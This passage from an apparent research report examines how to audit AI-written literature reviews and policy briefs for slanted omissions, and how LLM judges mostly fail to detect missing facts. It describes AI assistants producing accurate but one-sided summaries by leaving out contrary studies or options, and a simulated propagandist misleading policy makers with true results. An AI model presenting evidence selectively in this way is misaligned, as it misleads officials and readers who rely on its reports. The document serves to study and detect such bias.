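The main objection to this method is that all the runs may share a bias. Suppose the invented tutoring literature has ten favourable studies and ten others. An assistant reviews it 100 times and cites eight studies each time.

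| Favourable studies among the eight cited | Number of reruns |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 |

A summary that cites seven favourable studies has an m-value of 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, so it is typical of this assistant. But the same summary had a *p*-value of 0.02 in the comparison with the candidate pool, because random selection would rarely produce such an uneven split. A summary that cites four favourable studies and four others has an m-value of only 0.04, although its citations match the balance of the pool exactly. A low m-value is a reason to look more closely at a report, but that report may be fairer than the rest.

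Running more models helps only if they have different biases. Models from different companies have tended to favour the same papers, and they all rely on a published literature already skewed towards positive results.

In a small test, Lahlou's team checked whether their AI-assisted process would find a relevant theory outside the mainstream. The lead author knew of the theory but didn't mention it to the others, and the process missed it. If every rerun searches in the same way, all of them may miss the same work, so the auditor still needs a pool of studies built partly by other means. Reruns can add studies to the pool, but they can't show that it is complete. In Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, new names were still appearing in the tenth report.

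The restaurant experiment suggests that an auditor could test for a shared bias more directly by changing the literature and keeping the prompt fixed. The auditor could give the assistant a private collection of studies, then a copy with every result reversed and everything else unchanged. If the assistant had picked its eight tutoring studies for their methods, it should cite mostly the same ones again, even though seven of them would now be unfavourable. If it had picked them for their results, it should switch to studies that had become favourable. The studies would have to be invented or well disguised, because a model that recognised a famous paper might remember its real result.

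## Can a second language model find what is missing?

Most of the audits described so far take a lot of expert time. The usual shortcut is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, often for less than a cent. These judges are fairly good at finding statements that shouldn't be there, but many do little better than chance when asked whether anything is missing. They improve when they check separately for each finding on a list. Even then, the best method in the most detailed test missed more than half of the omissions.

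### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

A judge can catch an altered number by comparing a sentence in the summary with its source, but a missing study leaves no sentence to compare. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer can challenge an item that doesn't belong on a list, but to find an omitted item, the reviewer has to work out what the list should have contained, which the writer has already failed to do.

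Chen and colleagues tested whether language models can find omissions by using answer keys, such as all the words in a short list that contain a double letter. They added wrong words to some keys and removed correct words from others, then had models review them. The models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. On the simplest task, the detection rate was 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate for additions but only 9 points above it for omissions, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues add that a review process that mainly removes doubtful items will make omissions worse. A summary could therefore become more one-sided after an LLM judge has checked it, if the judge flags some of the contrary findings as doubtful but doesn't identify the missing ones.

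Models can struggle to find what is missing even when given the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, while an ordinary program that compares two texts would have scored 100%.

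For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code changes. Three models found the inserted lines with F1 scores of 86 to 99.5%. The same models scored about 57 points lower on average when looking for omissions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each part of its input to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This supports the explanation but doesn't help an auditor, who would have to know where the gaps were to mark them.

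These models date from early 2025, and newer ones can do better on simple tasks. When asked to list all the words that fit a rule, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 out of 1 without reasoning first and 0.98 with reasoning in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The same gain may not carry over to research summaries, because deciding which findings a summary should have included takes judgement, while a mechanical rule decided which words belonged.

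### Five hundred clinical notes

The most detailed test comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Like a research summary, a note includes only part of a longer record. In three audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54 to 86% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could find such omissions by comparing a note with the transcript.

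Fox and colleagues first needed complete notes. Two public collections of consultations included notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes that they checked differed materially from the consultation transcripts, typically in 7 to 11 places. (Auditors who treat a published systematic review as a complete list of the evidence could have a similar problem.) They therefore used a language model to extract a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies with one error each. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

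The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to check accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to answer once or combine eight answers. The researchers compared each judge's scores for the two notes in a pair. When the flaw was added or altered content, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%.

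In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain.

Several obvious remedies failed. One judge, which Fox and colleagues used in their own product, was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes. Combining eight answers made little difference. Software that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the best versions found some apparent improvements, but none held up on new consultations.

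A judge from the Gemini family had the same weakness with omissions, although one of its designs caught about 20% of them with few false alarms. Human reviewers may have less of a gap between omissions and factual errors. In a separate study, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught the two about equally often, though only a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task was different.

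### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. They did this in two ways.

The first method has separate steps. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A judge then checks whether the note includes each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In the second method, the model responds to a single prompt by listing the facts and checking them one by one, with enough room to reason. This method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

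| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge of the eight | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt catches more cases and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. But it returns only a score, while the separate steps identify the missing fact, so a person can check it.

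Neither method can establish that a note is free of omissions like these. If one note in ten has such an omission, the chance is still about 8% after the separate steps find nothing, and about 7% after the single prompt finds nothing. A flag is more informative, although about half the flags from the separate steps and 60% of those from the single prompt would be false alarms.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 63%, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. Combining the verdicts by flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as using a percentage cut-off with the same false-alarm rate. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained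 92.9%, so a percentage score hardly distinguishes them. A percentage could also mislead in an audit of a literature review, because a summary could cover 95% of the eligible studies and still omit the largest trial.

The separate steps were worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts. An auditor who uses this method needs another judge to check accuracy.

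The exact rates are unlikely to hold elsewhere. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes leave out more than one thing, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions the reviewers missed. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%. Anyone using such a judge would have to reset the cut-off on their own material.

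Fox and colleagues designed the separate-steps method and sell evaluation tools. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which that method and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which judgment, and agreed with the separate-steps method every time. But no independent clinician has checked whether the omissions in the test set matter.

### When the missing fact is mentioned somewhere else

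Both methods fail when a note states a fact twice and only the main statement has been removed. For example, the examination section may no longer record a physical finding that the doctor's conclusion still mentions. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7%), which is close to its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

In 55 of the 61 pairs in the whole collection where the note still mentioned the fact, the mention was under a different heading, so someone who read only the relevant section would miss it. That is a reason to flag the omission, though the judge is arguably right not to, because the fact is still in the note.

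A research summary could have the same fault. A review of the invented tutoring literature might mention a large unfavourable trial in its introduction, as an example of how researchers study tutoring, and then ignore it when weighing the evidence. A judge that checked only whether the trial appeared would pass the review. A better judge would check whether the trial's result appears in the part that supports the conclusion. Fox and colleagues propose a similar approach for clinical notes, scoring each section separately, but they haven't tested it.

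### Evidence closer to research summaries

A judge of literature reviews also has to recognise when a missing study disagrees with the ones in the summary. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested this on 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts from biomedical papers. Reviewers had sorted the questions by whether the findings were compatible, conflicted only because the studies used different conditions, conflicted in a way the abstracts didn't explain, or failed to answer the question. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, then tried to sort the questions into the same four groups.

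The models correctly classified 80.5% of compatible findings, but they tended to underrate conflict. They classified 29.7% of the conflicts due to study conditions as compatible, and 34.9% of the unexplained conflicts as due to study conditions. A judge model with this bias might detect that a summary left out a contrary trial but still classify the omission as making no difference.

The models also had trouble deciding which side of an unexplained conflict had better support. Even when they were told that the conflict was real and that they should choose a side, their conclusions agreed with the reviewers' in only 4 to 34% of cases. In most of the failures, the model didn't commit to a conclusion. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since the reviewers had also judged from a few abstracts. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on a model to decide what the whole pool supports.

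Models find contradictions more easily when someone has already found the right passages. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test on 24 papers about a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions within these papers, including one about which mice the researchers had used.

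| Model | Found in the full papers | Found in the relevant passages alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the models' limited capacity for long inputs. But choosing the passages also narrowed the search, which may have helped just as much. GPT-5 also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human evaluator had missed, although it reported two that weren't real. All these models are from 2025, and a contradiction within one paper differs from a disagreement between studies. Still, the result suggests that a judge should compare a summary with one study at a time, using the passage that reports the main result, instead of receiving fifty papers at once.

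News offers the closest match to selective presentation. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines news previews, each a headline and a picture, that can be accurate and still give a different impression from the full article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article emphasises public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. Two language models labelled each preview by comparing what a reader would understand from it with what the same reader would understand from the article. Li and colleagues kept only the cases on which both models agreed, and human annotators mostly confirmed the labels.

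The judges in this test received both the preview and the article.

| Judge | Misleading previews flagged | Fair previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the labels alone | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to compare the two impressions | 88% | 16% |

The largest model did far better than the clinical judges, and training let a small model nearly match it. This may be partly because the test set excludes borderline cases, since both labelling models had to agree. Headlines are also short, and an omission counts only if it changes the overall impression, while a clinical note can be missing one fact among dozens. Training the small model to compare impressions mostly made it more likely to flag previews, since its detections and false alarms both rose.

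The labelling method could still be useful in an audit. One model could state what a reader would conclude from the summary, another could state what a reader would conclude from the eligible studies, and a person could examine any large difference. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the second model would often be wrong when the studies disagree.

### Where the list has to come from

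In the clinical test, the transcript contained every fact that the note could have left out. A literature review has no such record. A judge that sees only the summary can't identify the missing studies. If it also sees the cited papers, it may find a contrary result in one of them, as in the image-model report, but it still can't find uncited papers.

The judge could try to list the relevant studies from memory. But models tend to favour the same well-known papers, so its list would probably have many of the same gaps as the summary. The list has to come from outside the summary, which means from a candidate pool that the auditor has built separately. The judge's job is then much smaller:

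1. For each study in the pool, read its main result and decide whether the summary reports it, quoting the sentence that does.
2. Decide whether that sentence is part of the argument for the summary's conclusion or only a passing mention.
3. Give the auditor the names of the missing studies, with their results, and not just a percentage.

A person would decide which omissions matter, just as when a model drafts the table of missing results for ROB-ME.

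The judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. The tutoring summary in the earlier example left out three of the ten favourable studies and nine of the ten others. If the judge were wrong about one study in ten on each side, it would report about 3.4 favourable studies and 8.2 others as missing, and the slant would still be obvious. Errors would do more harm if they were more common on one side, for instance if the judge often accepted a vague phrase such as "results varied" as a report of an unfavourable study. The auditor can check for this by reading the quoted sentences for the unfavourable studies.

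### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments tested whether a judge can tell that a literature review has left out studies on one side. The evidence that judges overlook omissions comes from clinical notes, word lists, poems, number sequences and code, and the evidence that a list helps comes mainly from the clinical notes. Both results probably apply to research summaries, but the detection rates could be very different.

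Researchers could test this with published systematic reviews whose studies have known results. They would first write a fair summary of each set of studies, then make several altered copies:

- one that leaves out the most important contrary studies
- one that leaves out the same number of studies at random
- one that mentions the contrary studies only in the background section
- one that includes every study but misreports a result.

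Each judge would see only one version, as it would in practice. Some judges would get only the summary, some would also get the cited papers, and others would get the full candidate pool, either all at once or one study at a time. Comparing results on the first two altered copies would show whether a judge detects slant or only missing studies. The third copy would test the case in which both clinical methods failed, and the fourth would show whether the judge finds errors more easily than omissions in this kind of text too.

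The test would need several hundred fair summaries to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, which matters a lot when most summaries are fair. In the clinical study, three false alarms in 112 complete notes were consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. The test should also include real AI reports in which experts have found omissions, since the clinical judges performed very differently on real notes than on constructed ones.

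## Which audits work for policy briefs?

A policy brief can mislead by leaving out an option or an outcome, even if it is fair to every study it cites. The audits that transfer best to briefs compare a document with a list of what it could have contained, provided the list includes options and outcomes as well as studies. The funnel plot transfers worst. No published study appears to have tested any of these audits on briefs written by AI.

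### How a brief differs from a review

A policy brief starts with a problem that somebody has to act on, rather than with a question about evidence, as a literature review does. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 13* (Lavis, Permanand and colleagues, 2009) describes a brief as covering the problem, the options for addressing it and the obstacles to carrying them out. A brief usually combines different kinds of evidence, such as trials to estimate an option's effects, official statistics to show the size of the problem, a case study from abroad and expert opinion. These have no common scale, so a brief rarely has a pooled effect.

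The writer also has to weigh costs and values, and many briefs end in a recommendation. The briefs that Lavis and colleagues describe make no recommendation and leave the choice to officials and the people it affects.

Writers of policy briefs often don't document how they chose the evidence. *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 briefs from ten organisations. Only 17 (34%) described where the writers had searched, 15 (30%) assessed the quality of the research and 10 (20%) described how certain the evidence was. All 15 briefs that assessed quality came from three organisations, and none of the 25 briefs from five others, including the World Bank, described a search. The sample included only briefs that covered a problem, options and implementation, so ordinary briefs may be less well documented.

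### One brief, three possible recommendations

Suppose a city has $1 million a year to help seven-year-olds who have fallen behind in reading, and it asks an AI assistant for a brief. In this invented example, the full evidence covers three options, with gains measured in months of extra progress.

| Option | Cost per pupil | Pupils helped | Gain per pupil, end of year | Total gain, end of year | Gain per pupil, a year later | Total gain, a year later |
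|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one tutoring | $1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Training for class teachers | $250 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Tutoring in groups of four | $250 | 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 | 1.5 | 6,000 |

The assistant compares one-to-one tutoring with teacher training, using results from the end of the year. It recommends one-to-one tutoring because it produces 5,000 months of progress, against 4,000 for teacher training. Every figure is true. But group tutoring would have easily beaten both if the brief had included it. And if the brief had kept to two options but added the results from a year later, teacher training would have been ahead by 4,000 months to 2,000.

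Adding up months of progress is a value judgement, because it treats a small gain for many pupils as equal to a large gain for a few. A city that cares most about the pupils furthest behind could still reasonably choose one-to-one tutoring. The brief should then give that priority as the reason, so that readers don't assume the evidence determined the choice.

A brief writer has other choices of this kind that a review of one treatment seldom involves:

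- **Groups:** an average gain can hide the fact that pupils still learning the language gained nothing.
- **Time span:** a chart that starts in an unusually bad year makes almost any programme introduced that year look successful.
- **Example country:** a country with plenty of trained tutors makes tutoring look easier to organise than it would be elsewhere.

### Turning two frameworks into a checklist

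GRADE is a system for rating how certain evidence is and how strongly it supports a recommendation. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to decisions about health systems and public health. A panel first states the problem, the options, the comparison and the main outcomes. It then judges the options against a fixed list of criteria, with the research evidence next to each judgement, and records its decision and reasons.

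In one example, a panel considered a proposal for women's groups that meet, usually monthly, to deal with problems around pregnancy. The panel named five outcomes: two measures of attendance at antenatal visits, births in a health facility, deaths of babies around birth and deaths of mothers. With that list on record, the omission would be obvious if a writer reported only a rise in attendance. The panel also stated whose costs it would count, which were the healthcare system's. A brief can make an option look cheaper by ignoring costs that fall on someone else.

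In the SUPPORT tools, a series of guides for health policymakers, Lavis and colleagues similarly suggest a table for each option, with rows for benefits, harms, costs, uncertainty, how the option works, and the views of the people involved. An auditor can combine the two frameworks into a checklist and apply it to the reading brief.

| Heading | What a brief should contain | What the reading brief left out |
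|---|---|---|
| Options | The realistic alternatives, including current practice | Tutoring in groups |
| Benefits and harms | The same outcomes for every option, over the same period | Reading a year later |
| Certainty | How far the evidence can be trusted | Whether the five months came from one trial or many |
| Costs | How much each option costs, and who pays | Any costs to parents |
| Equity | Effects on disadvantaged groups | Results for pupils still learning the language |
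| Acceptability | The views of those affected | Whether teachers want the training |
| Feasibility | Whether the organisation can carry it out | Whether the city can hire enough tutors |

Neither framework specifies which options to include, so a writer could fill in every heading for two options and never mention a third. Some omissions are normal. Lavis and colleagues note that many policymakers are used to seeing three options. The auditor should ask whether a missing option could plausibly have been better than the recommended one.

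The headings come from health policy, and Song and colleagues caution that GRADE's fit with politics is uncertain. For subjects outside health, an auditor could start from a government's own standard. APO's *The policy quality framework* describes a New Zealand standard that covers context, analysis, advice and action.

### What researchers have tested so far

Existing studies of AI in policy work mostly do not test how models choose evidence. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on turning a scientific paper into a policy brief, and compared the results with 85 briefs written by the papers' authors. A judge model gave the models average scores of 66 to 87 out of 100 on the writing tasks. Common faults included missing core findings, invented numbers and vague recommendations. But each brief drew on a single paper, so the models never had to choose between studies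 that disagreed. The human briefs are also an imperfect standard of balance, because researchers summarising their own paper may not mention work that contradicts it.

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, tested the final step, writing a recommendation. Their collection has 493 recommendations from 110 reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. Two annotators selected the evidence by going through every report and keeping only what had a clear link to one of its recommendations. Three models then wrote their own recommendations from that evidence, and five experts rated each of a random sample of 240.

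The consulting tasks in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) are closer to a full brief because they require an agent to combine many documents to support a decision. Three agents produced 210 responses to 70 prompts, and only 13 to 16% of each agent's responses were good enough to accept. These acceptance rates don't show how many of the rejected responses were one-sided.

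A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland suggests that a brief could lose its balance when the evidence is spread across a long document. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) gave some of the 143 participating staff tools based on GPT-4o. On questions about a long insurance document, staff with the tools scored 17% higher and finished 34% faster. They did well when the answer was in one section, but more poorly when they had to collect it from throughout the document. A fair brief depends on collecting evidence this way, since a policy's benefits and harms are often described in different places. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may be better at this.

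Choosing which outcomes matter is also difficult for AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *GenAI Falls Short Unless Humans Intervene, Study Finds* reports on research by Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert, who compared the objectives that AI tools and experts proposed for policy decisions. The tools proposed viable objectives, but the overall quality fell short without human help. If an assistant overlooks an objective such as lasting improvement, nothing prompts it to look for results a year later.

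None of these studies gave a model a full set of options and evidence and then checked whether it left out one side.

### What governments ask officials to check

Officials already use AI to prepare advice. In the UK, more than 221,000 civil servants took part in AI training between October 2025 and February 2026 that included drafting advice, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), describes official guidance on using AI to draft submissions to ministers. Officials must read the draft, make sure it is accurate and relevant to their work, and check that all sources are verified, but the reading brief would pass these checks.

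Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025), written for users of a British government AI tool, similarly tells staff to check facts against official sources and to use the tool for first drafts, not final output.

Rules elsewhere focus on protecting information. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Australia's Department of Finance restricts which AI tool staff may use according to the classification of the data, whatever the task. A recommendation to a minister could therefore fall under the same rule as meeting notes. DPMC (2025), the policy of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, likewise forbids staff from entering information classified above the level approved for a tool.

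In a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, an Australian department says its staff treat AI outputs as drafts or starting points for research, not as a basis for decisions. This is sensible, but a reviewer will notice that a draft leaves out an option only if they already know about that option. Under Australian Department of Finance guidance, staff don't always have to disclose AI use, and an auditor who doesn't know that an assistant wrote a brief won't think to ask for its search log.

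### Adapting each audit

A funnel plot needs at least ten comparable results, but a brief may cite only one figure for each option. The auditor can take the other results from a published review of that option and mark the brief's figure among them. If the brief cites a gain of five months and most studies of similar precision found two or three, the selection is easy to see. But the plot covers only one option at a time. If five months is the average for one-to-one tutoring, the plot will show no sign of selection, even though the brief leaves out a better option.

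Auditors can use ROBIS and AMSTAR 2 to assess the systematic reviews that a brief cites, but not its statistics, case studies or recommendation. Song and colleagues found several tools for assessing whole briefs, but none had been validated. None of the nine questions in the tool from the World Health Organization's European office covers the search or the certainty of the evidence. ROB-ME's table of missing results is easier to adapt. The auditor makes a row for each option and a column for each outcome, then marks which results the brief reported. For the reading brief, the row for group tutoring and the columns for the following year would be blank.

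Lavis and colleagues say that briefs can take days or weeks, which leaves little time for a full protocol. A one-page plan is enough to specify the problem, options, outcomes, time span and whose costs count. The official who commissions the brief can file this plan with the request. If a minister asked about only two of three options, the record will show that the assistant didn't drop the third.

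To compare a brief with a candidate pool, an auditor needs lists of the studies behind each factual claim, the policy options, the outcomes, and the places that have tried each option. Earlier briefs, responses to public consultations and foreign laws can supply options. Suppose twelve countries have tried a national tutoring programme and reading improved in four. If the brief's only example is one of those four, the assistant could have chosen it at random, since a random choice would be a success a third of the time. No test on a single example could show bias, but the auditor can tell the reader that reading improved in four of the twelve countries.

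A search log can show whether the assistant looked for an option such as group tutoring. In government, however, officials may select the evidence before the log begins. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a tool called Redbox that lets officials upload their own documents. If an official uploads only favourable reports, the log will show that the assistant used everything it had, so the auditor also needs the list of uploaded files. Successive drafts are useful too, because a human editor may have cut an option that the assistant included.

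When rerunning a brief, the auditor can record which options the assistant compares in each run and which one it recommends. If group tutoring, for example, appears in 30 of 40 runs but not in the brief under audit, its absence needs an explanation. The auditor can also change the intended reader. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, asked three chatbots to summarise six documents for four donors and gave them a description of each donor's priorities. An auditor could use the same design to test whether an assistant plays down a programme's costs when it writes for the minister who proposed it.

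A second model needs a checklist, and a single expert document is too narrow a basis for one. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built checklists for 99 types of financial report from 3,079 Chinese examples. The median report covered only 54% of the questions that experts asked in reports of its type. When the researchers kept only the questions covered by one source report, AI agents' scores rose by 10.5 points and their ranking changed. A checklist for briefs on reading should also draw on many earlier briefs, which would make it more likely to include group tutoring.

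The *RubricAtlas* checklists also name substitutes that don't count, such as an industry average instead of a comparison with named competitors. A checklist for briefs could reject a comparison with doing nothing when the real choice is between two programmes. Deleting an analysis lowered a report's score, so the method responds to omissions, and padding had no detectable effect. But the two judge models matched a human's verdicts on only 74% and 72% of the checks, and they didn't assess whether an analysis was correct.

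### Writing the opposing brief

Another audit suits policy briefs particularly well: having a second assistant argue for a different option from the same evidence. It doesn't require effect sizes or a common scale, so it can handle statistics, case studies and expert opinion together. It could work like this:

1. Fix the pool of evidence and the list of options.
2. For each serious rival to the recommended option, ask a model for the best accurate case, using only that pool.
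3. Check the citations, because a model told to argue for something may overstate its evidence.
4. List the findings that appear in an opposing brief but not in the original.
5. Ask two people who don't know which brief is under audit whether each finding would change the recommendation.

In the reading example, a brief for teacher training would point out that most of the gain from one-to-one tutoring disappears within a year, and a brief for group tutoring would point out that it helps four times as many pupils for the same money. The auditor has to name these rival options, because a model told only to argue against one-to-one tutoring might argue for spending nothing and leave out group tutoring.

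A persuasive opposing brief doesn't prove that the original was slanted. The simulated propagandist described earlier misled policy makers using only true results, and a capable model could do the same for a bad option. Giving the two briefs equal weight would also create false balance when the evidence is lopsided. The test is whether the original brief already dealt with the most important points against its recommendation. If it mentioned that the gains fade and explained why one-to-one tutoring was still worth the money, the opposing brief reveals a disagreement about values rather than an omission.

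Every brief leaves something out, so the auditor also needs to know how many important omissions an opposing brief would list when the original is fair. Researchers could measure this by writing opposing briefs against briefs that experts from different sides consider balanced, then against copies with one option or outcome removed. If the results don't distinguish the two sets, the method is measuring only how well a model can argue.
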